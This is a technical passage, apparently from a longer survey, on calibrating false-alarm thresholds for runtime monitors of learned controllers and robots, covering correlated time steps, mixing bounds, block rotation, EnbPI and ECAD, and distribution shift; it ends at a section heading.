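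This holds if the environment varies in the same way during calibration and deployment, and if the calibration runs use the same controller with a perfect monitor that knows the true position. Under these conditions, the machine behaves the same way in deployment as in calibration until the first alarm or fault. An early false alarm does not reduce safety, because the fallback is safe.

The researchers tested the method in a flight simulator on an aircraft taxiing down a runway. They had trained the vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the weather in the test could worsen during a run. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor's score was the error of a second network that tried to reconstruct each camera image, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 more for testing. The miss rate stayed within its bound at every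 setting, and there were almost no false alarms for miss-rate targets as low as 5%. With a 10% limit on the probability of leaving the runway or breaking another constraint, they observed no violations.

More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure. In the rest, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. The monitor detects large position errors, and some of these are harmless. After an alarm, the method does not allow a return to normal operation during that run. The guarantee also depends on a known model of the machine's motion and on accurate sensor readings for the fallback, such as the aircraft's speed.

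## Calibrating on correlated time steps

The guarantees so far treat each run, or one score from it, as a single data point. Some machines have too few runs for this, and others have none. A learned controller that regulates a cooling pump around the clock produces one long log of scores with no natural place to cut it. A robot with separate episodes may have only ten recorded successes, while a 1% target needs 99. Using every time step as a data point gives many more scores in both cases (an hour at 10 steps a second yields 36,000), but most of them may be near copies of their neighbours. The threshold formula would still return a threshold, because it works on any list of numbers.

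### Ten runs pooled into a thousand steps

Suppose we record ten normal runs of 100 steps each, and the score stays constant within a run, perhaps because it mostly reflects that day's lighting. The runs are independent, and no two have the same score. We pool the 1,000 steps and ask for a per-step false-alarm rate of 1%. The formula gives k = ⌈1,001 × 0.99⌉ = 991. When the scores are sorted, the run with the highest score fills positions 901 to 1,000, so the threshold equals that run's score.

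A step from a new run exceeds the threshold exactly when the new run scores higher than all ten recorded ones. This has probability 1/11, so the per-step false-alarm rate is 9.1%, nine times the target. The alarms come in bursts of 100 because a run that exceeds the threshold at one step exceeds it at every step.

The rank argument depends on the new score being equally likely to land in each of the 1,001 positions, which is false here. If it were true, the false-alarm rate would be 10/1,001, or 1.0%, because the ten positions from 992 to 1,001 lie above the threshold. But the new score cannot land inside a block of 100 equal scores. It can reach only positions 1, 101, 201 and so on up to 1,001, each with probability 1/11. Of these, only position 1,001 lies above the threshold, so the actual false-alarm rate is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The positions would be equally likely if the pooled steps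 were exchangeable, but they are not, because swapping the new score with a calibration score would put a different value into an otherwise constant run.

Because the user keeps one threshold, an individual monitor's false-alarm rate can be even further from the target. In this example, 90% of possible calibration sets give a true rate above 1%, and 10% give a true rate above 20%.

Calibrating on more runs reduces the error, but using more steps per run does not. If we pool m runs of equal length that are exchangeable with the new one, the average per-step false-alarm rate is at most alpha + (1 − alpha)/(m + 1), however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other. At most a fraction alpha of the calibration steps lie above the pooled threshold, so even if every step of the new run did too, at most a fraction (m × alpha + 1)/(m + 1) of the steps in all m + 1 runs would lie above it.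 The lowest threshold that leaves at most this fraction of all the steps above it does not depend on the order of the runs, so the new run's expected share of steps above it is at most the same fraction. The pooled threshold is at least as high, so the bound holds for it too.

With ten runs and a 1% target, this limit is 10%, and the example comes close to it. With 99 runs, the limit is 2%, and constant scores give exactly 1%. The limit applies only to the per-step rate.

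### A stream whose correlation fades

The pump's log is a single run, so the calculation above gives no useful limit. Calibration can still work if the log is stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of a stretch of scores doesn't depend on when the stretch starts, and if the correlation between scores fades as the time between them grows. A long log then passes through the various normal conditions many times, roughly in the right proportions. As the log grows, the fraction of its scores above any fixed level approaches the probability of exceeding that level, so the threshold approaches the level that normal scores exceed with probability alpha. The scores just after calibration still resemble the last few scores in the log, but those are a tiny part of it.

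The log's length matters relative to how long the correlation lasts. If the pump alternates between quiet and noisy weeks, a threshold calibrated on one quiet day is too low for the next noisy week, even though that day's log contains 864,000 scores.

We can express the loss as an effective sample size. Let r_h be the correlation between alarms h steps apart at a fixed threshold, where an alarm counts as 1 and a quiet step as 0. A log of n steps then determines the alarm rate about as precisely as

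n / (1 + 2 × (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …))

independent steps. The table assumes that r_h = r^h, so the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each step. It applies the formula to an hour of scores and a 1% target.

| Correlation between neighbouring alarms (r) | Steps worth one independent step | Effective sample in an hour | Standard deviation of the monitor's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36,000 | 0.05 points |
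| 0.9 | 19 | 1,895 | 0.23 points |
| 0.99 | 199 | 181 | 0.74 points |

At a correlation of 0.999, the hour is worth only 18 independent steps, far fewer than the 99 needed for a 1% target.

The same quantity determines how much the alarm rate varies in use. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, study a threshold calibrated on n steps and applied to the next m. If the dependence dies out fast enough, the fraction of those m steps with an alarm approximately follows a bell curve around the target rate alpha. Its variance is V × (1/n + 1/m), where V is alpha × (1 − alpha) for independent scores and larger when alarms cluster. In simulations of two processes that resemble financial data, the standard deviation was 1.40 and 1.97 times the value for independent scores, so one independent step counted for about as much as two steps of the first process or four of the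 second.

To estimate V, Zhai and colleagues cut the calibration log into blocks, compute the fraction of scores under the threshold in each block, and multiply the variance of these fractions by the block length. An operator can then judge whether an unexpected alarm rate is due to chance or a wrong threshold. Suppose the pump monitor, calibrated on an hour of scores for a 1% rate, raises alarms at 3% of steps in its first hour. If alarms at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, the excess is about six standard deviations, so something is wrong. If the correlation is 0.99, the excess is about two standard deviations, so chance is a plausible explanation.

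Ignoring the correlation makes such checks unreliable. In the two simulations, a test that assumed independence rejected a correct threshold 16% and 32% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, intervals meant to contain 90% of values contained about 91.2%. The difference was significant under a test that assumed exchangeability, but not under one that allowed for correlation.

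In some processes, the correlation fades so slowly that the sum in the formula is infinite. Zhai and colleagues simulated one with over a million calibration steps and as many test steps, or 29 hours of each at 10 steps a second. With a 10% target, the alarm rate over the test period still ranged from about 6% to 16% in the middle 95% of cases. The error in this process shrinks with the fifth root of the log's length, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

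### Bounds under mixing

Most of this theory concerns prediction intervals. A value falls outside its interval exactly when its score exceeds the threshold, so the results apply directly to false-alarm rates.

The theory replaces exchangeability with mixing, a condition that makes precise the idea that correlation fades over time. The mixing coefficient β(τ) measures how dependent the scores after a gap of τ steps are on the scores before it. It is the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's true probability and the probability it would have if the two stretches of scores were independent. A process is β-mixing if β(τ) falls to zero as τ grows.

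Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, use such a gap to repair the rank argument. They delete τ neighbouring scores from the sequence that ends with the new score, which leaves two almost independent stretches. Putting the later stretch first then barely changes the joint distribution, but it moves one of the calibration scores into last place. The new score is therefore about as likely to rank among the highest as that calibration score. Averaging over all the places where one could make the cut gives, for a stationary process and a score fixed beforehand,

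P(false alarm at the next step) ≤ alpha + τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ).

The second term accounts for the deleted scores, each of which could shift the new score's rank by one, and the third accounts for the remaining dependence. The bound holds for every τ, so we can choose the τ that makes it smallest. If scores more than 60 steps apart are independent, the false-alarm rate exceeds the target by at most 0.17 percentage points after an hour of calibration. After ten minutes, the excess could be as much as 1 point, which would double a 1% rate.

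Barber and Pananjady also construct stationary processes whose excess is at least about (1 − alpha)/4 times the bound, so no bound that holds for all β-mixing processes can be much tighter. In their simulations, the scores came from moving sums of random noise, and the excess was roughly proportional to the length of the sum divided by n.

This result covers one step at a time. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) also bounds the fraction of alarm steps over a whole test period, which corresponds to the long-run alarm rate. With high probability, this fraction stays within a margin of the target, and the margin shrinks as both the log and the test period grow. If the dependence fades fast enough, the margin is of the same order as for independent data. For a single step, however, the paper's allowance is of order √(τ/n), compared with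 τ/n in Barber and Pananjady.

Both bounds need a value for β(τ), which is hard to estimate from a log. They can also be too loose for the low rates that monitors need. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) evaluates an allowance of the form τ/T + 2β(τ) for T = 2,000 steps of a process in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus noise. The allowance is 3.3 percentage points for ρ = 0.90, 6.2 for 0.95 and 23 for 0.99. Adding even the smallest of these to a 1% target would more than quadruple it. The actual error rate hardly changed with ρ, but the methods tested adjust themselves during use, which would hide some of any increase caused by correlation.

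Oliveira and colleagues tested ordinary split conformal prediction on a process of the same kind, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate stayed below 11% for ρ up to 0.99, then rose to 19% at 0.999 and 23% at 0.9999. The method would probably do worse at calibrating raw scores. The scores in this test were the errors of a model that predicted each value from the previous 11, and those errors should be much less correlated than the series itself.

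Mixing can also fail for simple processes. Suppose each value is half the previous one plus either 0 or ½, chosen by a coin toss. The correlation halves at every step, but the binary digits of each value record every earlier toss, so the present never becomes independent of the distant past. Zhai and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much changing one random input, such as a single toss, alters later scores. Their bound on the per-step rate requires only that this influence decays fast enough. In a simulation with a variant of the coin-toss process and a 10% target, the error rate was 11.2% with 32 calibration steps and 9.8% with 4,096.

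### Rotating whole blocks

A bound on each step does not limit the probability of an alarm at some point in the next minute. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, test a whole future window at once. For a monitor, their method works as follows:

1. Append the new window of scores to the calibration log and cut the result into K blocks of the same length as the window.
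2. Rotate the sequence by whole blocks, so that each block takes a turn in last place. The order of steps within each block stays the same.
3. For each rotation, compute one number from the last block, such as the sum or the maximum of its scores.
4. The p-value is the share of the K rotations whose number is at least as large as that of the actual new window.

The rotations form a mathematical group, so rotating the sequence before computing the K numbers only changes their order. If the rotations also leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged, the actual window's number is no more likely than any other to be among the highest. The bound is then exact. This condition is much weaker than full exchangeability, which would also require invariance to shuffling individual steps.

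A real log does not quite satisfy this condition, because rotating it joins its end to its beginning. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the method is still approximately valid if the numbers from the blocks form a stationary, strongly mixing series (a weaker condition than β-mixing) and any model behind the score is accurate. A monitor whose score is fixed before calibration meets the second requirement, because there is no model left to estimate. The approximation improves as K grows.

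The smallest possible p-value is 1/K. To bound the probability of an alarm in a one-minute window at 1%, K must be at least 100, so the log must last at least 99 minutes. Sliding the blocks one step at a time gives many more p-values, but overlapping blocks share most of their scores and add little information.

There is little evidence that the method works on windows longer than one step. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated series of 100 or 200 steps in which neighbouring errors had correlation ρ. The error rate stayed close to the 10% target except when ρ was very high, but the window was a single step, so the simulations mainly tested ordinary conformal prediction on correlated errors.

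Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) tested split conformal prediction with blocks of two and three steps in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*. On three stationary processes, with 300 calibration steps and 50 repetitions, the block version's error rate visibly exceeded the 10% target, while that of ordinary split conformal prediction was very close to it. Blocks are therefore worth testing on recorded normal data before use.

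### Prediction errors in a sliding window

Another approach is to change the score so that less correlation remains. A model predicts the next observation from recent ones, and the score is the size of its error. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) lists two well-known methods that exploit the temporal structure of such errors, EnbPI and SPCI, both by Chen Xu and Yao Xie.

EnbPI trains an ensemble of about 25 models, each on a random sample of the log drawn with replacement, so each model's training data omits some steps. The score of a past step is the error of the average prediction from the models that did not train on it, so the method needs no separate calibration set. The threshold is a quantile of these errors. As new observations arrive, their errors replace the oldest ones.

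*Conformal time series decomposition with component-wise exchangeability* (Prinzhorn, Nijdam and colleagues, 2024) summarises the assumptions. Each observation must be the sum of a function of known inputs and an error, and the errors must be stationary and strongly mixing. The ensemble must also come close to the true function as data accumulate. The excess over the target then has a finite-sample bound and goes to zero as the sample grows. The guarantee applies to a single time step.

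EnbPI uses the same threshold for all inputs at a given time. SPCI instead trains a second model to predict the quantile of the next error from current information, so the threshold rises when large errors are likely. If errors cluster, this can break up the bursts of false alarms that a fixed threshold produces. SPCI's guarantee for dependent data also covers a single step, and it holds only in the limit and if the second model learns the true quantiles.

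The table compares what these approaches assume and bound.

| Approach | Main assumptions | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal on all steps | Stationary and β-mixing | The false-alarm probability at one step, or the fraction of alarm steps over a period, each with an allowance |
| Block rotation | Blocks stationary and strongly mixing, accurate model or fixed score | The false-alarm probability for a whole window, approximately |
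| EnbPI | Errors stationary and strongly mixing, accurate model | The false-alarm probability at one step, approximately |
| SPCI | Accurate model of the error quantiles | The false-alarm probability at one step given current information, in the limit |

With a sliding window, a monitor can adapt to the fault it is meant to detect, a problem that forecasting does not have. Suppose the window holds 36,000 scores, the target false-alarm rate is 1%, and a fault begins that keeps the scores higher than any normal one. After 360 steps, or 36 seconds, the fault's scores make up the top 1% of the window. The threshold then lies among them, and most of the alarms stop while the fault continues. Leaving out every score that raised an alarm would instead make the threshold too low, because the window would lose its highest normal scores. One solution is to add new scores only after somebody has confirmed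 that the period was normal.

### ECAD on traffic data

*Conformal Anomaly Detection on Spatio-Temporal Observations with Missing Data* (Xu and Xie, 2021) turns EnbPI into an anomaly detector called ECAD. ECAD ranks each new prediction error within a sliding window of past errors to obtain a p-value, and raises an alarm if the p-value is at most alpha. Xu and Xie describe its false-alarm control as approximate, under the same conditions as EnbPI.

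The experiment used hourly traffic counts from 20 road sensors in 2020, with the first six months for training and the rest for testing. The researchers deleted 40% of the training data at random and filled the gaps with predictions. A recurrent neural network predicted each count from the previous five hours of data at the five nearest sensors. The target was 5%.

An hour was labeled anomalous if its count fell outside the 1st to 99th percentile of the previous three hours' counts at the sensor and its three nearest neighbors. With only 12 counts for comparison, an ordinary morning rise in traffic could qualify. At the four sensors with published results, between 24% and 38% of hours were anomalous.

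ECAD's F1 scores, which combine the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were 0.81 to 0.86. None of the nine other detectors exceeded 0.61, but most of them were weak. Marking every hour as anomalous scored 0.39 to 0.55 and beat at least seven of the nine at each sensor.

Xu and Xie report the second to fourth columns of the next table. The last two follow from them by arithmetic.

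| Sensor | Anomalous hours | Anomalies caught | Alarms that were correct | Normal hours with an alarm | All hours with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 32% | 93% | 79% | 12% | 38% |
| 14 | 38% | 91% | 77% | 17% | 45% |
| 5 | 31% | 88% | 80% | 10% | 34% |
| 3 | 24% | 92% | 72% | 11% | 31% |

The false-alarm rate in normal hours was two to three times the 5% target. More surprisingly, ECAD raised alarms in 31 to 45% of all hours (last column). Xu and Xie left the anomalous hours in the training data, so this rate should have been about 5% if the test months had resembled the training months.

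There are several possible reasons. Traffic in the second half of 2020 may have differed from traffic in the first half. One network served all 20 sensors, although their traffic patterns differed. ECAD also measures past errors from an average of the ensemble's predictions but new errors from their 95th percentile, so the two are not directly comparable even in a stationary stream. The experiment cannot separate these effects. It shows that ECAD can find this kind of anomaly, but it is not evidence that ECAD controls false alarms.

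ECAD failed at sensor 4, where only 0.66% of hours were anomalous. It detected almost none of those hours, and nearly all of its alarms were false. Xu and Xie suggest training a separate model for such sensors. Most monitors of learned controllers would face failures about as rare as the anomalies at sensor 4, so the results for the other four sensors are a poor guide to how well ECAD would monitor a learned controller.

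### Choosing the data point

The practical ways to calibrate a monitor on correlated steps differ mainly in what they treat as one data point. The table assumes a 1% false-alarm target and a stationary log, recorded at 10 steps a second, in which scores more than a minute apart are nearly independent.

| Remedy | One data point | Rate it bounds | Minimum recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all steps | A time step | Per step, with an allowance | 100 minutes to keep the allowance at 1 point |
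| Thinning | One step a minute | Per step, almost exactly | 99 minutes |
| Block maxima | The highest score in a one-minute window | At least one alarm in a minute | 99 minutes, or 197 with a minute's gap between windows |
| One summary per run | A whole run | Per episode, exactly | 99 runs |
| Prediction errors | The error at one step | Per step | 99 steps if the errors are independent, plus training data |

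**Thinning** means calibrating only on every g-th step, with g large enough to make the remaining scores nearly independent. This discards some information. If neighbouring alarms have a correlation of 0.9, an hour of scores is equivalent to 1,895 independent steps, but keeping every 44th step, which reduces the correlation to 0.01, leaves only 818. In return, the remaining scores can be counted as nearly independent, so the exact calculations for independent scores apply approximately, including the Beta distribution of the true rate. In the example of ten constant runs, keeping one step per run leaves ten scores. The formula then gives no threshold for a 1% target, whereas calibrating on every step would give a misleading one.

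Block maxima suit continuous operation when someone has to respond to every alarm, however short. They amount to the block rotation of Chernozhukov and colleagues with the maximum as the summary statistic. The blocks should be long compared with the correlation time, or neighbouring maxima will be correlated.

Shorter windows do not reduce the amount of calibration data needed. To bound the probability of a false alarm in an eight-hour shift at 5%, we could record 19 shifts and calibrate on the maximum monitor score from each. With one-minute windows, a union bound over the shift's 480 windows requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per window, which takes 9,599 minutes of recording, or about 20 shifts.

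**One summary per run**, such as the episode maximum, remains the best choice when there are enough runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* uses the maximum of a smoothed score for each run of a two-armed robot. It calibrates on 32 random halves of the held-out runs and averages the thresholds. The rank argument applies to each threshold but not to their average.

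Using prediction errors as scores can remove the correlation between time steps. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the observations consist of a very persistent component plus independent noise. A model that predicts the persistent component leaves only the noise as its error, so the scores are independent and the standard guarantee is exact. Prinzhorn and colleagues apply the same idea less strictly by splitting a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and treating only the remainder as exchangeable. They call this a hypothesis because no decomposition of real data is perfect.

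When a model uses the last L observations, its errors at neighbouring time steps depend on shared data. Barber and Pananjady show that this adds about L/n to the allowance, where n is the number of time steps in the log. For a model that looks back 11 steps and a log of 36,000 steps, this adds about 0.03 percentage points.

The larger drawback is that prediction errors measure change, while a fault may be a persistently abnormal level. Suppose the pump's vibration is 0.99 times its previous value plus noise, and a fault raises it by three standard deviations and keeps it there. A monitor on the raw vibration, calibrated at 1%, raises an alarm at about 75% of the steps during the fault. The prediction error is about 21 times its normal standard deviation at the first step, but from the second step on, the fault adds only 0.2 standard deviations to the error, which is too little to notice.

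If the same fault develops over 1,000 steps, the prediction error never shifts by more than about 0.23 standard deviations, so this monitor would probably miss it. Detecting slow pump wear therefore requires a monitor on the raw level, and calibrating that monitor requires a log much longer than the correlation lasts.

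## When deployment differs from calibration

Correlation between time steps means that a recording contains less information than its length suggests, and a longer recording makes up for this. Distribution shift, a difference between calibration and deployment conditions, is a separate problem. Suppose all sorting episodes are independent, but somebody replaced the lamp above the table after calibration. The bell curve of the highest scores in normal episodes keeps its shape but moves up by half a standard deviation. A threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate under the old lamp then has a rate of 22%. Recording a million more episodes under the old lamp would not help, because the threshold would still be calibrated to that lamp.

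### The cost of a shift of known size

Total variation distance measures the size of a shift as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

One such event is that a normal episode's highest score exceeds the threshold. If the distance between normal episodes in calibration and in deployment is d, this event is at most d more likely in deployment, whatever the threshold. In calibration conditions its probability, averaged over calibration sets, is at most alpha. Therefore

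P(false alarm in deployment) ≤ alpha + d.

With a target false-alarm rate of 10% and a shift of 0.05, the limit is 0.10 + 0.05, or 15%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same limit for prediction sets.

A shift can raise the false-alarm rate by the full total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. If the new conditions move one normal episode in twenty from below the threshold to above it, the distance is 0.05 and the rate rises from 10% to exactly 15%. Most shifts of this size raise the rate by less. For example, moving Gaussian scores up by an eighth of a standard deviation also gives a distance of 0.05, but raises the rate only to 12.4%. Fifty new episodes would not reliably reveal such a shift, because their average score has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, which is larger than the shift itself.

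Because the penalty is added to the target, it matters most for low targets. A shift of 0.05 turns a 1% limit into 6%.

The relevant distance is the one between the scores, and it may be much smaller than the distance between the camera images. Anybody could tell the old lamp from the new one in a single image, so the distance between the images is close to 1 and gives no useful limit. The scores, however, may barely differ if they ignore brightness. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of falling below each value, and that is enough for an alarm threshold. If a software update starts rounding the scores to two decimals, the total variation distance jumps to 1, because rounded and unrounded scores almost never coincide, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance hardly changes.

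### New tasks and scenes

A new task can shift the scores by any amount. The monitor VLA-TuG, for example, had a 37% false-alarm rate on unseen tasks, against a 20% target. New tasks can also make the score less informative. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compares detectors for the robot policy OpenVLA by balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A detector based on similarity to familiar episodes scored 0.76 on tasks seen in training and 0.64 on unseen ones. Another, based on the Mahalanobis distance from familiar episodes, fell from 0.67 to 0.51. Recalibration could correct the second detector's false-alarm rate, but it would still be barely better than random guessing on new tasks.

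If a robot will keep receiving new tasks of the same general kind, we can treat each task as one data point. We keep some tasks out of all training, record one normal episode of each, and calibrate on those episodes. If the next task is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the rank argument limits the false-alarm rate on its normal episodes, averaged over possible tasks. A 10% target then needs at least nine held-out tasks, no matter how many episodes we have from other tasks. The limit does not cover kinds of task that nobody considered when choosing the held-out ones.

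### Gradual change

Conditions can also change unintentionally. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in operator behaviour and surroundings as reasons its conformal guarantee may not hold in deployment.

Suppose wear in the sorting arm's joints raises the normal scores by one standard deviation over 10,000 episodes, or 56 hours of work. A false-alarm rate that starts at 10% reaches 22% halfway through and 39% at the end, although no two neighbouring episodes differ noticeably. Drift in the other direction is harder to notice because it causes fewer false alarms. If normal scores fall by half a standard deviation, perhaps because the arm now moves more slowly, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 3.7%. But if the scores of failures fall too, the monitor misses more failures.

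### Changes caused by the monitor

A monitor that stops the robot changes the episodes it watches, but this does not invalidate its calibration as long as the first alarm ends the episode. We can show this by comparing two runs with the same starting state, disturbances and random numbers in the policy. One run has no monitor, and in the other a monitor stops the robot at the first alarm.

1. Until the first alarm, the monitor only reads data. Both runs therefore have the same observations, actions and scores.
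2. The monitored run has an alarm exactly when the highest score of the unmonitored run exceeds the threshold.
3. If the unmonitored run is normal, it is exchangeable with the calibration runs, so this happens with probability at most alpha.

Here, a "normal" run is one that would have succeeded without the monitor. Stopping the robot at an alarm cuts the run short, but it cannot change whether a first alarm occurs. The argument requires that computing the score never delays the controller and that every episode starts under the usual conditions. After a stop, somebody has to put the blocks back, because the calibration set contains no episodes that begin with the blocks half sorted.

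The guarantee does not cover what happens if the robot resumes after an intervention. The run then differs from what it would have been without the intervention, and the arm may be in a position that uninterrupted runs rarely reach. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a scripted recovery in which the arm freezes, sometimes lowers and opens its gripper, and then retracts before the policy takes over again. For one policy in altered scenes, 14 of 66 failed episodes had at least an even chance of success at some point if the policy simply carried on. Allowing the script as a second option raised that number to 34. Under other conditions, the script made success less likely.

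One solution is to use a separate threshold after operation resumes. We calibrate it on runs that triggered a first alarm, resumed and then succeeded, and we let a second alarm end the run. If one normal episode in ten triggers a first alarm and all of these still succeed after the intervention, collecting the nine runs needed for a 10% target takes about 90 normal episodes.

Changing the first threshold later also changes which runs enter this calibration set. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) analyses rules that influence their own data in this way. If the data come from operation under one rule and the user then deploys another, the limit rises by at most the total variation distance between the data distributions under the two rules. Two thresholds lead to the same run unless one triggers an intervention that the other does not. If this happens in 3% of runs, a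 10% limit becomes 13%.

### What field data can show

Once a monitor's alarms stop the robot, the records no longer show which alarms were false. Suppose that in 1,000 episodes the monitor raises 150 alarms, and 800 of the other 850 episodes succeed. The false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0, if all the alarms were correct, to 150/950, or 16%, if all were false.

The operator can estimate the false-alarm rate by ignoring a few alarms at random where this is safe. Suppose the monitor raises 150 alarms and the operator lets the robot continue after 15 of them, chosen at random. If the robot succeeds 10 times, about 100 of the 150 alarms were false. The false-alarm rate is then about 100/900, or 11%, with a standard error of about 2 points. Ignoring only the alarms that look wrong would bias the estimate. In simulation, restoring states, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do, makes it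 unnecessary to ignore alarms.

Field records also distort the miss rate. Suppose 100 runs are heading for a fault, and the monitor raises an alarm before the fault in 60 of them, at the fault in 35 and not at all in 5. The miss rate is 5%. But the 60 early alarms stopped the robot before the fault, so the records contain only 40 faults, and 5 of these, or 12.5%, came without an alarm. The general miss-rate bound of Sinha and colleagues includes a penalty for the difference between the calibration faults and the deployment faults that no earlier alarm prevented.

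Recalibrating on field records can raise the false-alarm rate. If every alarm stops the episode and the calibration set contains only episodes that ran to the end, it is missing every normal episode that scored above the old threshold. With a 10% target and many episodes, the new threshold leaves 10% of the remaining 90% above it, so the true false-alarm rate is 19%. Recalibrating the same way again raises it to 27%, and a third time to 34%. Episodes with ignored alarms can correct this. If the operator ignored one alarm in ten, each successful episode with an ignored alarm should count ten times in the calibration, because it represents ten normal episodes that raised an alarm.

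### Weights for a known change of inputs

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* gives some calibration episodes more weight than others. The method suits cases where the mix of conditions changes but the distribution of normal scores under each condition stays the same. Each calibration episode is weighted by the likelihood ratio of its condition, the condition's probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. The new episode's weight is assigned to an artificial score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score with at least a fraction 1 − alpha of the total weight at or below it.

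Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two groups whose frequencies change. In the sorting task, the groups could be small and large blocks. Suppose 40 of 50 calibration episodes use small blocks, but half of the blocks in deployment are large. If a threshold causes false alarms in 5% of normal episodes with small blocks and 30% with large ones, the overall false-alarm rate is 10% in calibration and 17.5% in deployment. The weight for each group is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for small blocks and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for large ones. Applying these weights raises the threshold enough to bring the overall rate in deployment back to at most 10%.

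Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives 32 episodes here instead of 50. When the new block is large, the infinite score receives 2.5/52.5 of the total weight, so the lowest usable false-alarm target is 4.8%, compared with 2.0% for 50 unweighted episodes.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target error rate of 10%. Ordinary conformal prediction had an error rate of 9.8%, which rose to 17.8% when the mix of test conditions changed. With the correct weights, the error rate under the changed mix was 9.2%, although it varied more between repetitions because the effective sample was smaller.

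The researchers knew the weights in this experiment because they had created the shift. A user can count block sizes, but estimating likelihood ratios for camera images is much harder. Weighting also cannot make up for a condition missing from the calibration set. Under a new lamp, for example, the likelihood ratio is zero for every calibration episode. The method therefore corrects only for changes in how often known conditions occur.

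### Fixed weights for drift

When the shift is unknown but probably gradual, the user can simply trust recent episodes more. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound for any weights between 0 and 1 that the user fixes beforehand. The threshold is again a weighted quantile, this time with a weight of 1 for the infinite score. For independent episodes, the false-alarm rate is at most

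alpha + 2 × (w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n),

where w_i is the weight of calibration episode i and d_i is the total variation distance between that episode and the new one. If the data are exchangeable after all, the ordinary guarantee holds in full.

The factor of 2 comes from the proof, which swaps the new episode with a calibration episode and so changes the distribution in two places. If all calibration episodes come from one distribution, the simpler argument above avoids this factor, so a shift of 0.05 gives a bound of 15% rather than 20%. The weighted bound is useful when the calibration episodes themselves come from different distributions.

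For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues suggest a weight of ρ^j for the episode j places before the new one, with ρ slightly below 1. If the distance grows by at most ε per episode, the penalty is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). For the sorting arm's worn joints, ε is about 0.00004. If the 1,000 calibration episodes just before the new one are weighted equally, the penalty is at most 4 percentage points. Setting ρ = 0.99 lowers this bound to 0.8 points but reduces the effective sample size to about 199.

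After a sudden change, the penalty is at most ρ^k, where k is the number of calibration episodes since the change. With ρ = 0.99, it takes about 300 normal episodes under the new lamp for this bound to fall below 5 percentage points. A smaller ρ makes the bound shrink faster but makes low false-alarm targets unattainable. With ρ = 0.95, the bound falls below 5 points after 59 episodes, but the calibration weights add up to less than 19, so the infinite score always has more than 5% of the total weight and a 5% target gives no usable threshold.

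Barber and colleagues tested weights with ρ = 0.99 on forecasts of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a target error rate of 10%. Unweighted intervals missed 14.8% of the values, mainly in the middle of the period, when the transfers were more erratic. Weighted intervals missed 11.0% and were 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, the unweighted intervals missed 10.1%.

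In that experiment, the calibration data kept growing. If the calibration set is fixed, even its most recent episode soon becomes old. After 5,000 further episodes of wear, the bound on the sorting arm's penalty grows by up to 40 points, whatever weights are used. Weighting therefore handles drift that occurs while the calibration set is being recorded, but not drift that continues long afterwards.

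### A threshold for a declared amount of shift

A user who cannot describe the shift can instead declare its maximum size. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this for monitors that predict the rest of a run and check it against a formal safety requirement. The declared limit applies to whole trajectories and can use any measure of difference in the f-divergence family, such as total variation distance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same construction.

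To keep the false-alarm rate at or below alpha under any shift of total variation distance d, we calibrate at alpha − d. The table shows the tradeoff for a 10% limit. The last column assumes a large calibration set and the earlier bell-curve example, in which failures score two standard deviations higher than normal episodes.

| Declared shift | Calibrate at | Minimum calibration episodes | Failures caught |
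|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 8% | 12 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 19 | 64% |
| 0.08 | 2% | 49 | 48% |
| 0.10 or more | – | no usable threshold | – |

The guarantee depends on the declared distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, which is hard to check. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating this distance without the two densities impractical, and proposes other ways to quantify the loss in coverage using unlabelled deployment data. For a monitor, unlabelled episodes include failures, so a rising failure rate would look like a shift in normal episodes. The user would then raise the threshold when the monitor was most needed.

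### Calibrating on perturbed episodes

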